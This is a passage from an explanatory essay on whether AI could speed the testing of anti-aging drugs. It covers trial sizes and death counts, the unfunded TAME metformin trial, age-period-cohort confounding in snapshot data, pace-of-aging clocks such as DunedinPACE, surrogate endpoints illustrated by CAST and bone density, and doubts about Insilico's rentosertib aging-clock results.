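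That saving is roughly the most that a better analysis of the dates of death could achieve, whether by a person or an AI system. The information is missing because the two groups have barely diverged. The fourth premise is therefore close to true for drugs that slow aging modestly. Researchers can still shorten a trial by enrolling more people, but the number needed rises so steeply that a short trial is infeasible. They would need to measure something that responds sooner than death, such as a reliable biomarker.

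### A drug that reverses aging

A drug that reversed aging would be far easier to test. Suppose it gave 80-year-olds the death rate of 40-year-olds, which is 0.22 percent a year. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, about 50 untreated people and 2 treated people would die within a year. If the drug had no effect, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a hundred billion.

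Schoenfeld's formula gives an even more extreme answer of about four deaths, but that is too few, because the formula is unreliable when the number of deaths is very small. If the drug did nothing and the two groups were the same size, all four deaths would still fall in the same group one time in eight. Six deaths, all in the untreated group, would pass the usual 5 percent test. Among 1,000 untreated 80-year-olds, six deaths would take about six weeks.

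The trial would be quick because it enrolled people old enough to have a high death rate. At 80, one in twenty people dies each year, but deaths are much rarer at 50. Even if a drug cut the death rate of 50-year-olds by two-thirds, to that of 30-year-olds, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would have only about four deaths in the untreated group and one in the treated group in the first year, too few to show that the drug works.

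No existing drug comes close to such an effect. But if an AI system found a way to reverse aging, a trial would take far less time to show the benefit than if it found a way to slow aging by a tenth, even though a way to reverse aging would probably be much harder to find.

### Late harms and lasting benefits

Enrolling more people can help a trial detect rarer harms, but not harms that appear only after the trial ends. Suppose a drug eventually gives one user in fifty a cancer that never appears before the tenth year. A five-year trial would record none of these cancers, whether it enrolled a thousand people or a million.

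Metformin, a diabetes drug that many researchers consider a candidate for slowing aging, has a mild side effect that develops slowly. In a long American study, about 7 percent of people assigned to metformin had a vitamin B12 deficiency after 13 years, compared with 5 percent on placebo. The risk grows the longer people take the drug (Barzilai, Crandall and colleagues, 2016, *Metformin as a Tool to Target Aging*). Doctors can treat a B12 deficiency easily, but they might not be able to treat the effects of a new drug after 13 years.

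A one-year trial also can't show how long the benefit lasts. If treated 80-year-olds died at the rate of 40-year-olds during that year, they might then age normally and take four decades to return to the death rate of 80-year-olds, or the effect might wear off in two years. The trial's results would be the same in either case.

Older drugs such as metformin, which doctors have prescribed for more than sixty years, have a longer safety record than new ones. Laboratory tests could rule out some of a new drug's dangers in advance, but only those that researchers thought to test for and that appear in cells or animals.

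Not everyone would have to wait for evidence of long-term safety. An American aged 80 can expect to live another 9.4 years, so may reasonably accept a possible harm after fifteen years in exchange for a large benefit now. A 40-year-old can expect another 41 years and has much more to lose. Regulators could let old people take a drug first and learn about its late effects from them. But healthy younger people, who might gain most from preventing aging, would then have to wait longest for evidence that the drug is safe.

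### TAME, the trial that has not started

The best-known proposal for a trial against aging is TAME, short for Targeting Aging with Metformin. It would enroll more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 American research institutions and last six years, according to *The TAME Trial*, the project's official page from the American Federation for Aging Research. The federation hopes a successful trial would persuade the US Food and Drug Administration to recognize aging as something a drug can treat.

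TAME would use a composite endpoint. *Recommendations for biomarker data collection in clinical trials by longevity biotechnology companies* lists its components: heart attack, coronary heart disease, most cancers, mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and death. Nir Barzilai, who leads the project, said on the website Peter Attia MD that the researchers will look at deaths only for trends, because death on its own is not the trial's endpoint.

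About 15 percent of Americans aged 72, the middle of TAME's age range, die within six years. A trial of 3,000 such people would record about 450 deaths over that time, enough to reliably detect a hazard ratio of about 0.74. If 6 percent a year had one of the events in the composite endpoint, as in Norn Group's illustration, the trial would record about 900 events, enough to detect a hazard ratio of about 0.8.

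Both calculations assume that metformin works at full strength from the start. If it only slowed aging, its benefit would start at zero and grow, and it would have to cut the slope by roughly 80 percent for TAME to detect the effect reliably. Hardly anyone expects an effect that large from metformin. TAME is therefore better suited to finding a drug that promptly prevents several diseases than one that gradually slows the process behind them, and a negative result would not rule out that metformin slows aging modestly.

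TAME could also miss a benefit of metformin because its volunteers would start the drug late in life, at 65 or older. In one experiment that Barzilai and colleagues describe, metformin lengthened the lives of female mice by 14 percent on average when treatment began early, but the effect was smaller when it began later.

The case for testing metformin comes largely from medical records. In one British study, diabetic patients who took it survived about as long as similar people without diabetes, even though the patients started out heavier and with more illnesses. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* cautions against treating such comparisons as proof, because nobody assigned the treatment at random.

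Randomized evidence is less encouraging. Between 1996 and 1999, the Diabetes Prevention Program assigned people at high risk of diabetes to metformin, a placebo or an intensive program of diet and exercise. NIH's *For adults with prediabetes, lifestyle intervention lowered risk* (2026) reports that researchers followed 1,173 of them through 2021. By then, 85 percent of the metformin group and 87 percent of the placebo group had at least two chronic conditions, which was not a statistically significant difference. The lifestyle program reduced the risk of having at least two by 21 percent.

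If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 670 people on metformin or placebo developed two or more conditions. By Schoenfeld's formula, that is enough to reliably detect a 22 percent reduction, but a 10 percent reduction could easily be missed. Following the same people for longer would add little, since most have already had the event. The study also counted conditions such as arthritis and high blood pressure, which are not part of TAME's endpoint. Even so, two decades of follow-up make it less likely that metformin has the large, broad effect TAME could detect.

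TAME has no results because it has not begun. Barzilai and colleagues described the design in June 2016, and a six-year trial that started then would have ended in 2022. In September 2026 it still lacked funding, according to *Professor Nir Barzilai's Journey to Beat the Biology of Time*, an interview in the Israeli newspaper Globes (Weinreb, 2026). Metformin is cheap and off patent, so no drug company stands to earn much from proving that it works.

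## What cannot be learned from snapshots, however clever the analysis

Trials like TAME take years to fund and years to run, so it would help greatly if an AI system could work out what slows aging from existing data. The third premise of the scarcity argument is that nobody can do this. Part of that premise follows from mathematics alone when the data come from people whom researchers measured but did not treat.

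### When more data would not help

A researcher who measures ten people may get a misleading average by chance, and can fix that by measuring ten thousand. Other questions would stay open even if the researcher measured everyone alive, because two different answers would produce the same measurements. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition for statistical models, which is roughly that each possible value of the quantity must lead to a different distribution of data.

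According to Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans formally separated identification problems from the problem of small samples in 1949. Manski writes that researchers cannot solve identification problems by collecting more data, although better data may help. Greater intelligence likewise cannot solve them, because a cleverer analyst can extract more of the information in a dataset, but a dataset contains no information about which of two answers is right if both fit every measurement equally well.

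### Two worlds with the same snapshot

Suppose researchers test the blood of a million people in 2026 and find that a certain marker is one unit higher for each year of age. The 50-year-olds average 50 units and the 70-year-olds average 70.

In world A, everyone's marker rises by one unit a year as they age. In world B, nobody's marker ever changes, but people born earlier have higher levels, perhaps because they absorbed more of some pollutant as children. The 2026 measurements are the same in both worlds, and testing a billion people would not change that.

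If the marker is harmful, a drug that stopped it from rising would be valuable in world A. Someone who took the drug from age 50 to 70 would end up with 50 units instead of 70. In world B the drug would be useless, because the marker does not rise as people age. An AI system that had only the 2026 snapshot could not tell whether the drug was worth developing. New blood samples from the same people in 2031 would answer the question, because those who were 50 at the first test would have 55 units in world A and still 50 in world B.

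Even follow-up cannot always separate aging from other causes. In world C, people born earlier have higher levels, as in world B, and a contaminant in the food supply also adds one unit a year to everyone's level. A person with 50 units in 2026 will have 55 in 2031, just as in world A, although aging does not cause the increase. More visits would not distinguish world A from world C, because the measurements in both match every year.

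| World | Why older people have more of the marker | Born 1956, tested 2026 | Born 1976, tested 2026 | Born 1976, tested 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aging raises it | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| B | Earlier generations started higher | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| C | Earlier generations started higher, and a contaminant adds one unit a year to everyone | 70 | 50 | 55 |

Researchers call this the age-period-cohort problem. Age effects come from growing older. Period effects come from the calendar year and can reach people of all ages, as a famine does. Cohort effects come from when a person was born, and often reflect experiences that a generation shared early in life, as *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* explains. The three are hard to separate because a person's age is always the current year minus their year of birth:

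$$\text{age} - \text{year} + \text{birth year} = 0$$

*Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) works through the consequences. Suppose an analyst thinks the marker changes by $a$ units per year of age, $p$ units per calendar year and $c$ units per year of birth. Adding any number $s$ to both $a$ and $c$, and subtracting it from $p$, leaves every predicted measurement unchanged. World A, where $a$ is 1 and $p$ and $c$ are 0, becomes world C when $s$ is −1.

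This affects only steady trends. If the marker jumped at age 50 in every generation, people born in different years would show the jump in different calendar years, and the analyst could safely attribute it to age.

### How often snapshots mislead

In *Design and model choices shape inference of age-varying genetic effects*, Schoeler, Wiegrebe and colleagues (2026) used UK Biobank to estimate how 31 traits change with age, first from a snapshot of up to 498,845 volunteers of different ages, and then by following up to 99,459 of them for an average of 11 years. For seven traits, the two methods gave opposite answers. The snapshot suggested that people smoke and drink more as they get older, but the follow-up showed that they cut down. The older volunteers came from generations that smoked and drank more. The number of medications people take also appeared to rise about three times as fast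 in the snapshot as it did in the follow-up.

Differences between generations accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the gaps between the two methods. Twenty-four traits changed in the same direction under both methods, so snapshots are often roughly right. But an analyst with only the snapshot would not know that it gave the wrong direction for the other seven traits, or which traits those were.

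Even this comparison needed the outside assumption that period effects were negligible. Schoeler and colleagues checked it by leaving out visits made during or after the COVID pandemic, and the results barely changed. That check could reveal a sudden shock, but it could not rule out a slow, steady trend, which is the kind of period effect the equation above conceals.

A snapshot can mislead even about people of the same age, because they may have started from different levels. Grødem, Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues (2026), in *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life*, analyzed 18,520 brain scans from 8,311 healthy adults. Before age 60, almost all the differences between people in the size of most brain structures had been there since young adulthood. A 50-year-old with a small hippocampus, a structure important for memory, had probably had a small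 one as a young adult too. Even at 80, differences in the rate of change explained at most half of the variation in size. The researchers calculated that after 60, a longer gap between scans would greatly improve estimates of how fast a person's brain was changing, while extra scans within the same period would help only modestly.

Aging clocks trained on calendar age rely on snapshots too. In DUSRA's *Clarifying the biological and statistical assumptions of cross-sectional biological age predictors*, Marije Sluiskes and colleagues concluded in 2024 that such methods commonly depend on an assumption that snapshot data cannot test. In effect, the methods treat a marker's link with calendar age as a guide to its link with biological aging. These two links can differ greatly. Body mass index is a cause of 30 diseases, but because it is not strongly related to age, it ranked only 26th in importance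 for women and 28th for men in the clock described in *A Biomarker-based Biological Age in UK Biobank*.

### What perfect follow-up would still leave open

Now suppose researchers have recorded everyone's level of the marker every day from birth to death, and people whose marker rises quickly die at twice the rate of those whose marker rises slowly. The marker might be damaging their arteries, or chronic inflammation might be damaging their arteries and also raising the marker, which would itself be harmless. Both explanations can fit the records exactly, but a drug that lowered only the marker would save lives only if the first were true. The order of events would not distinguish the two explanations, because inflammation could raise the marker years before it did noticeable damage.

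Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that a neural network flexible enough to reproduce any pattern in observational data can still be unable to predict the effects of an intervention from those data alone. Many networks would fit the same records equally well but predict different effects for a drug. There are exceptions, but in the mathematical sense they make up a zero share of all possible causal systems.

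Roundworms show the difference between predicting lifespan and controlling it. Worms that stay vigorous longer tend to live longer, but many drugs and genetic changes affect vigor and lifespan to different degrees, according to research quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Problem with Biomarkers of Aging*. Similarly, *Poor sleep is robustly correlated with accelerated aging* describes the evidence for a causal link in humans as mixed.

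### Where outside knowledge can break the tie

The proof by Xia and colleagues applies to data without outside assumptions. If the analyst has a correct diagram of which variables can affect which others, their method can determine whether the data are enough to work out a drug's effect and, if so, estimate it. Drawing that diagram requires trustworthy knowledge from outside the dataset.

Mendelian randomization is one way to use genetics to test whether a marker is harmful. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so a variant that raises a marker works somewhat like a randomized trial that begins at conception. If carriers die younger, the marker is probably harmful, provided the variant does not affect survival in some other way. Schoeler and colleagues tried a version of this method for change over time, testing whether variants that alter how body mass index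 changes with age also alter blood pressure. The estimate was in the expected direction but very uncertain, because they had found few suitable variants. A drug started at 70 also may not have the same effect as a variant carried from birth.

Known mechanisms can help as well. A chemist could distinguish world C from world A by testing the food supply for the contaminant.

In a natural experiment, an accident or an arbitrary rule divides similar people into groups. When Wales introduced a shingles vaccine in 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get it, while those born earlier were permanently ineligible. Pascal Geldsetzer of Stanford University and colleagues compared people born just before and just after the cutoff, who were otherwise nearly identical, and estimated that the vaccine prevented about one in five dementia diagnoses over seven years. They did not have to recruit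 anyone, and they did not have to wait because the seven years had already passed.

More intelligence could help a great deal in finding such opportunities. An AI system could search the medical records and laws of many countries for similar cutoffs, combine them with genetic and laboratory results, and look for flaws in each comparison. *Causal Parrots* (2023) suggests that language models can get around the limits of observational data because their training text includes causal facts people have already written down. Those facts would help less with a mechanism nobody has studied.

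An AI system could also settle any question by inventing a suitable assumption, so the assumptions need evidence too. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger. An analyst who makes only credible assumptions may have to accept a range of answers. In the 2026 snapshot, suppose only that the marker never falls with age and that later generations never start with higher levels. Aging then raises the marker by between zero and one unit a year, and the drug would prevent a rise of between zero and 20 units over 20 years.

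The third premise is therefore true of snapshots alone, and usually true of follow-up data alone when the question is about a treatment's effect. It is false wherever someone can find a good enough assumption from outside the data.

### Turning twenty years of follow-up into one blood test

Follow-up data can also be useful far beyond the people who supplied them. The best example is DunedinPACE, a blood test that estimates how fast a person is aging. Belsky, Caspi and colleagues (2022), in *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging*, built it in four steps:

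1. They used a study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, within a single year, 1972–73. The study had measured 19 markers of the heart, lungs, kidneys, liver, immune system, metabolism and gums at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45.
2. For each person, they estimated how fast each of the 19 markers was changing per year.
3. They added up each person's 19 rates and scaled the total so that the average person aged one biological year per calendar year. The slowest aged 0.4 years per year and the fastest 2.44.
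4. They took DNA methylation data from blood drawn at age 45 from 817 of these people, and searched about 81,000 reliably measured sites for a combination that matched the pace of aging. The resulting formula uses 173 sites.

This design avoids several problems with snapshots. Everyone was born at about the same time, so differences between generations cannot explain why some appeared to age faster. Any steady trend that affected everyone equally would cancel out of the comparison. Because the researchers used rates of change, someone who merely started with poor lungs did not count as aging quickly.

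The finished test needs only one blood sample, but it depends on the twenty years of follow-up that researchers used to learn which methylation patterns accompany rapid decline. Anyone who uses the test relies on that follow-up and assumes that the same patterns mean the same thing in other people. The blood also came from the end of the twenty years, so the formula was fitted to past decline, which did not establish whether it could predict future decline.

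Tests in other groups are encouraging on both points. Among 2,471 Americans with an average age of 66, a score one standard deviation faster than average was associated with a 65 percent higher hazard of death. In a group of 771 older men, the hazard was 26 percent higher. The score also rose over time in 536 men who gave repeated samples, so its rise with age is not just a difference between generations. Its correlation with the original twenty-year measure was 0.78, but this was calculated in the same people whose data produced the formula, and it would probably be lower in other people.

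Belsky and colleagues used a standard form of linear regression, not an advanced AI model. Their earlier version of the test, based on twelve years of follow-up and three rounds of measurements, had a correlation of only 0.6. They attribute the improvement partly to the fourth round and partly to dropping methylation sites that gave inconsistent readings, both of which gave the algorithm better data.

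The Dunedin study is unusual because nearly all its surviving members keep coming back, so the method might have worked only there. *An epigenetic speedometer to measure Pace of Aging* (Marella, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with the children of the original volunteers in the Framingham Heart Study, whom the study began following in Massachusetts in 1971. Biomarker Network's *FraminghamPACE* (2026) lists eight rounds of examinations, during which the average age rose from 36 to 67. The new test, FraminghamPACE, predicted healthy lifespan in independent groups, and calorie restriction slowed the pace of aging it measured in a randomized trial. The pace of aging also increased with age, as it had with DunedinPACE, according to the extract in Fight Aging!'s *A New Pace of Aging Clock Derived from the Framingham Heart Study*.

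This is good evidence that the method works outside one New Zealand city, although the Framingham data are weaker in two ways. The volunteers were of mixed ages, so differences between generations could again affect the results. The number examined also fell from 4,988 in the first round to 2,985 in the eighth, when researchers collected the blood, so anyone who had died by then could not contribute to the formula. But the researchers did not have to wait another 35 years to build the test.

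### A fourfold improvement that may not be real

*A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Biological Age and its Longitudinal Drivers* (Dunbayeva, Li and colleagues, 2025) appears to make an even stronger case for repeated measurements. It used data from 5,033 people who visited a research project in 2019–2020 and again in 2021–2022. A model that used measurements from single visits explained only 13 percent of the variation in women's ages and 11 percent in men's. Adding each person's yearly rate of change in measures such as cholesterol, weight and blood pressure raised this to about 50 percent.

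The design does not justify much confidence in that improvement. The researchers trained the model on the first visit and tested it on the second, but with the same people and exactly the same rates of change. The model could have used those rates to identify individuals. Suppose one woman's cholesterol rose by 0.13 units a year while her body mass index fell by 0.21, a combination that probably nobody else had. If the model learned that the person with those rates was 52 at the first visit, it could predict 52 again at the second and be wrong by only about two years, without having learned anything about aging.

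The other models' results fit this explanation. A linear model, which is much less able to memorize individuals, explained only about 11 percent of the variation. Dunbayeva and colleagues attribute the gap to complex, nonlinear relationships, which is also possible.

Even a real improvement would not have shown that the model could forecast, because calculating the rates required data from the second visit. The model also predicted calendar age, which was already known, rather than illness or death. A fairer test would train the model on some people and test it on others, using rates from two early visits to predict who later fell ill. It would need a third round of data, collected after enough volunteers had become sick.

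## Biomarkers as stand-ins for years of follow-up

A trial that counted deaths would need about 1.7 million people to show within three years that a drug slowed aging by a tenth, while one that used an aging clock might need only about 6,000. After three years, the treated people would be about 0.3 years younger on the clock than the rest. A trial of 6,000 people could detect that gap if people of the same age typically differ by five years on the clock and repeat readings agree fairly well. The smaller trial would show that the drug changed the clock, but this would be evidence of longer or healthier lives only if changes in the clock reliably went with changes in health.

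### Prediction, response and surrogacy

A marker can replace deaths in a trial, as a surrogate endpoint, only if the size of a treatment's effect on the marker predicts the size of its effect on deaths. It isn't enough for the marker to predict death and respond to treatment. Gray hair does both, since dye removes it, but it isn't a valid measure of whether an aging drug works.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice published the classic criteria:

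1. The treatment changes the marker.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The marker predicts the outcome.
4. The treatment affects the outcome only through the marker, so people with the same reading have the same risk whether or not they took the treatment.

If $Y$ is the outcome, $S$ the marker and $Z$ the treatment, the last criterion is:

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Hair dye clearly fails this test, because an 80-year-old with dyed brown hair is much more likely to die this year than someone whose hair is naturally brown.

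Most drugs do more than one thing, so few markers will meet the last criterion exactly. Checking it also takes a trial that recorded the outcome, and even a large trial can't rule out a small effect that bypasses the marker. Statisticians therefore often compare whole trials. For each trial, they plot a point showing how much the treatment changed the marker and how much it changed the outcome. If the points lie close to a sloping line, researchers can use the line to predict a new drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the marker. This method requires many trials, since even a trial of 100,000 people supplies only one point.

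### Extra heartbeats and the CAST trial

In the 1980s, extra heartbeats after a heart attack seemed to cardiologists to be a good marker of a patient's risk of death. Heart attacks often cause these beats by damaging the heart's muscle and electrical system. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Drugs such as flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

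The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began testing this idea in 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports the results for flecainide and a similar drug, encainide. The trial enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, and assigned 755 to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. The investigators stopped after an average of ten months because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo. The risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs should have prevented, was 3.6 times as high.

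The drugs did suppress the extra beats. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, treated patients had about as many rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood flow as the others, but theirs were more often fatal. The drugs affected survival in a way that counting extra beats could not reveal, which violates Prentice's last criterion. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, in 1992, with more deaths among the treated patients.

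CAST exposed the harm quickly because its patients were at high risk. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial of the same size in healthy 50-year-olds would need about five years to reliably detect a 2.5-fold increase in deaths. If regulators accepted a misleading marker for an aging drug, many healthy people could take the drug for years before anyone noticed any harm.

### How bone density became a surrogate

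Bone density shows how much evidence it can take to get a marker accepted. Doctors have used density scans for decades to diagnose osteoporosis, which makes bones break easily, but companies still had to count fractures to prove that a new drug worked. The think tank IFP estimates that such trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people, often run for three to five years or more, and cost more than $500 million.

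Regulators had good reason to be cautious, because a pivotal trial had found that fluoride raised bone density without reducing fractures. Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone mineral, which makes the bone denser but also more brittle.

In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to test whether bone density was a reliable surrogate in trials of other drugs. Nearly every osteoporosis trial had already measured density, so they did not have to invent a marker or run a new trial. But the data were scattered among about 15 companies, and many datasets had changed hands through mergers and licensing deals. The researchers had to find each dataset and negotiate its release while also teaching and doing clinical work, with about $2 million in funding over more than a decade. They eventually collected data from 52 randomized trials with more than 160,000 participants, according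 to UCSF, where one of the project's leaders works.

*The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) applied the trial-level test to 22 of these trials, with 122,235 participants. In the table below, $r^2$ is the share of the variation in fracture prevention between trials that changes in hip density explain. A value of 1 would mean that changes in density predicted the effect on fractures perfectly. The threshold is the smallest gain in density over placebo that predicts a statistically significant reduction in fractures.

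| Fractures | $r^2$, density change at 12 months | $r^2$, density change at 24 months | Threshold at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 0.59 | 0.73 | 1.43% |
| All except spine | 0.27 | 0.53 | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 | 3.07% |

If a new drug raised bone density by 2.5 percent more than placebo over two years, researchers could predict fewer spine fractures but could not confidently predict fewer hip fractures. About a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. The analysis included 80,502 people but only 14 trials, so the true $r^2$ for hip fractures could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.65. Bone density measured at 12 months instead of 24 was a worse predictor of every type of fracture.

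The team submitted its first formal letter to the FDA in 2018. In March 2024, the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research announced that the agency would rule within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but the ruling took 21 months. On 19 December 2025, the FDA accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint in late-stage trials for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025). IFP expects such trials to need only 500 to 1,000 people.

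In *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, Kawaguchi (2026) points out that the evidence behind the decision concerns average differences between groups, so it does not show that an individual whose bone density rises will avoid a fracture. Kawaguchi also warns that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) found that the relationship between bone density and fractures held for drugs with different mechanisms, but they could only check mechanisms already tested in people.

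A surrogate for benefit also provides little information about harm. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its efficacy goals in a program with more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned it after an analysis found an increased risk of stroke. A trial of 500 women would probably have missed that risk.

Bone density took twelve years to qualify, and IFP infers that a new marker could take several decades because researchers must first generate the data. That may be too pessimistic if AI improves quickly. SABRE's leaders said that gathering the data took longer than any other part of the project, and most of the remaining delay was regulatory. An AI system could search for datasets, reconcile their formats and draft legal agreements much faster than a few busy professors. But it could not have supplied the fracture data, which SABRE had because companies had spent decades running fracture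 trials to get their drugs approved.

### What 51 studies show about aging clocks

TranslAGE, the database of treatment studies that Sehgal and colleagues built, contains almost as many studies as SABRE but about a hundredth as many people. It also has no long-term outcomes, so it can show only which clocks respond to treatment.

The researchers calculated 16 clocks and 94 other methylation markers from blood taken before and after each treatment. They expressed each change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people of the same age differ. On several widely used clocks, 0.2 standard deviations is about one year.

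The treatments lowered epigenetic age by an average of 0.06 standard deviations across all the clocks, or roughly four months. Of the 51 treatments, 19 significantly lowered epigenetic age across the clocks and 5 significantly raised it. Drugs had a larger average effect (0.09) than diet and exercise (0.04), while supplements and medical procedures had no significant effect as groups.

Clocks trained to predict death or the pace of aging responded more consistently than clocks trained on calendar age. DunedinPACE, the pace-of-aging test built from the New Zealand study, fell significantly after 16 treatments and rose after only one. But even the best clocks gave conflicting results about which treatments worked. DunedinPACE improved in 8 of 15 lifestyle studies and responded to relatively few drugs. GrimAge2, a clock trained to predict death, improved in 8 of 14 drug studies but only one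 lifestyle study. A company could therefore influence whether its treatment appears to work by choosing which clock to use.

The responses were also much larger in sick people. One clock, PCPhenoAge, fell by 0.32 standard deviations in the 10 studies of people with a disease, about 0.28 more than in the 41 studies of healthy people. No clock's average response in healthy people remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This is a serious gap because healthy people are the ones who would take a drug to prevent aging.

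A clock's response to an intervention is hard to interpret. Metformin produced some of the strongest changes in TranslAGE, yet the Diabetes Prevention Program found no clear effect of the drug on chronic conditions. Quitting smoking, which prevents deaths, significantly lowered only one of the five most responsive general clocks. These mismatches could have other explanations, because the metformin studies involved different people and the smoking study may have been too small or too short. But if the clocks were good surrogates, they would ideally respond more to quitting smoking than to metformin.

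The 94 other markers, which include estimates of particular proteins and scores for individual organs, may help explain such mismatches, because a single overall number can hide a large change in one organ. Quitting smoking improved the lung score most, and gastric bypass surgery improved a metabolic score by 0.43 standard deviations without significantly lowering any of the five general clocks.

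Sehgal and colleagues do not claim to have validated a surrogate. They lack long-term outcomes, and they note that nobody has established how much a clock reading must change to matter to a patient. Several clocks were also trained on risk factors such as C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, so a drug that reduces inflammation might improve the reading without slowing aging. Drugs that block the inflammatory protein TNF had some of the most consistent effects in the database, but the people taking them had arthritis or inflammatory bowel disease.

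Small studies can also produce false positives. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* re-examined two published studies that had each reported a benefit on one clock, and neither result held on any of the 11 other clocks tested. A person's readings also vary over hours or days. *Biological versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks and Implications for Disease Prognosis* compared 18 clocks, and only PCGrimAge was as consistent as the 6,000-person calculation above assumes.

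### Rentosertib: slower aging or a treated lung?

In 2026 Insilico Medicine reported that patients taking rentosertib, a drug it had designed with generative AI, looked biologically younger within weeks. The patients had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. According to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*, 42 of the trial's 71 participants agreed to have their blood proteins measured. The company ran 2,841 proteins through six aging clocks built by different groups. The largest effect came after four weeks in people taking 30 milligrams twice a day. They measured 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected on the clocks trained on calendar age.

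That is far too large an effect for a drug that only slows aging. Even a drug that stopped aging completely for four weeks would leave people just four weeks younger than they would otherwise have been. Either rentosertib reversed years of aging in a month, or the clocks were partly measuring something else.

Epigenetic clocks can also move for reasons other than aging. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* includes data on 30 patients, averaging 78 years old, who were tested before and after major surgery. At least four of twelve methylation clocks rose significantly within a day. Earlier research found that such increases can reverse, so clocks seem to reflect how ill someone currently is as well as how much they have aged.

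In the published reviews of *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, the Insilico paper, one reviewer wrote that many of the proteins that differ between old and young people also differ between sick and healthy people of the same age. A successful treatment for lung fibrosis would therefore make patients look younger on the clocks even if it had no effect on aging.

The Insilico team replied that improvements in breathing were only weakly related to improvements on the clocks. The group taking 60 milligrams once a day gained 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while the placebo group lost 20. But the 60-milligram group's clock results were less consistent than those of the group taking 30 milligrams twice a day. The reviewer answered that lung capacity is an incomplete measure of the disease, because a patient could have less inflammation without breathing better.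 The mismatch could also be noise, since each group had only about 11 people.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. The team made 54 comparisons and found 21 significant changes, whereas randomly shuffling the patients between groups produced an average of 0.15. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told The Next Web that the agreement between six independent clocks convinced him. Agreement makes it less likely that one badly built clock produced the result. But the reviewer noted that the clocks share many proteins, and a drug that treated the lungs could improve all six.

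The team eventually agreed that its evidence could not settle the question, toned down its claims and removed an analysis that the reviewer had called circular. That analysis had shown that rentosertib changed many of the proteins that the clocks use, as would be expected of any drug that changed the clocks' readings. The team had also looked for comparable data on existing fibrosis drugs but found little. If those drugs made patients look equally young on the clocks, the likelier explanation for rentosertib's effect would be that it had treated the disease. A trial in people without fibrosis would be a better test.

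### The circularity objection

Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* objects, as Transformer does, that finding out whether a clock is reliable requires the slow, expensive lifespan studies the clock was meant to avoid.

Aging researchers also lack treatments known to work. A trial-level test needs some treatments with large effects on the outcome and some with small ones, because otherwise researchers cannot estimate a slope. Osteoporosis researchers had several classes of effective drugs, whereas nobody has yet shown that any drug slows aging in people. Aging researchers could use drugs that prevent deaths in other ways, such as statins, which lower cholesterol. But a clock that passed that test might be a surrogate only for the benefits of heart drugs.

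The objection is much weaker when the task is to find a treatment, because a clock can help with that without being a surrogate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and that a clock responds to 8 of those 10 and to 99 of the 990 that don't. Researchers who tested only the 107 drugs that moved the clock would find most of the effective ones with about a tenth as many trials. They would still need outcome data to prove which 8 of the 107 work.

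Even for proof, the objection assumes that the long studies have yet to begin. Some of them finished years ago.

### Testing the clocks on finished trials

If a completed trial stored blood from before and during treatment, researchers can run a clock on the samples today and compare the results with what later happened to the participants. The European trial DO-HEALTH tested vitamin D, omega-3 supplements and exercise in 2,157 older adults, and the three together reduced cancer and early signs of frailty. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* reports that omega-3 also slowed several epigenetic clocks, and that combining the treatments added to the benefit on one of them, PhenoAge.

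That is encouraging, but in COSMOS the clock results did not obviously match the deaths. Two trials are also too few to settle the matter, given that SABRE used 14 to 21 trials for each of its comparisons.

If 20 finished trials each had two samples from each of 1,000 people, researchers would have 40,000 samples to test. At the rate planned for UK Biobank, they could measure the proteins in less than two months. Finding 20 suitable trials would be harder. Methylation clocks need DNA from blood cells, so a trial that kept only plasma could not be used for them, though it might still work for protein clocks.

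AI could help with the search and the paperwork, as it could have helped SABRE. It could also look for a better clock in the samples, but more computing power makes it easier to find one that fits only by chance. If it tested 5,000 proteins against the outcomes of 14 trials, and none had any real connection with those outcomes, the best would still typically have an $r^2$ of about 0.7, nearly as high as bone density's 0.73 for spine fractures. It would have to test its choice on trials it had not used, and there may be very few left.

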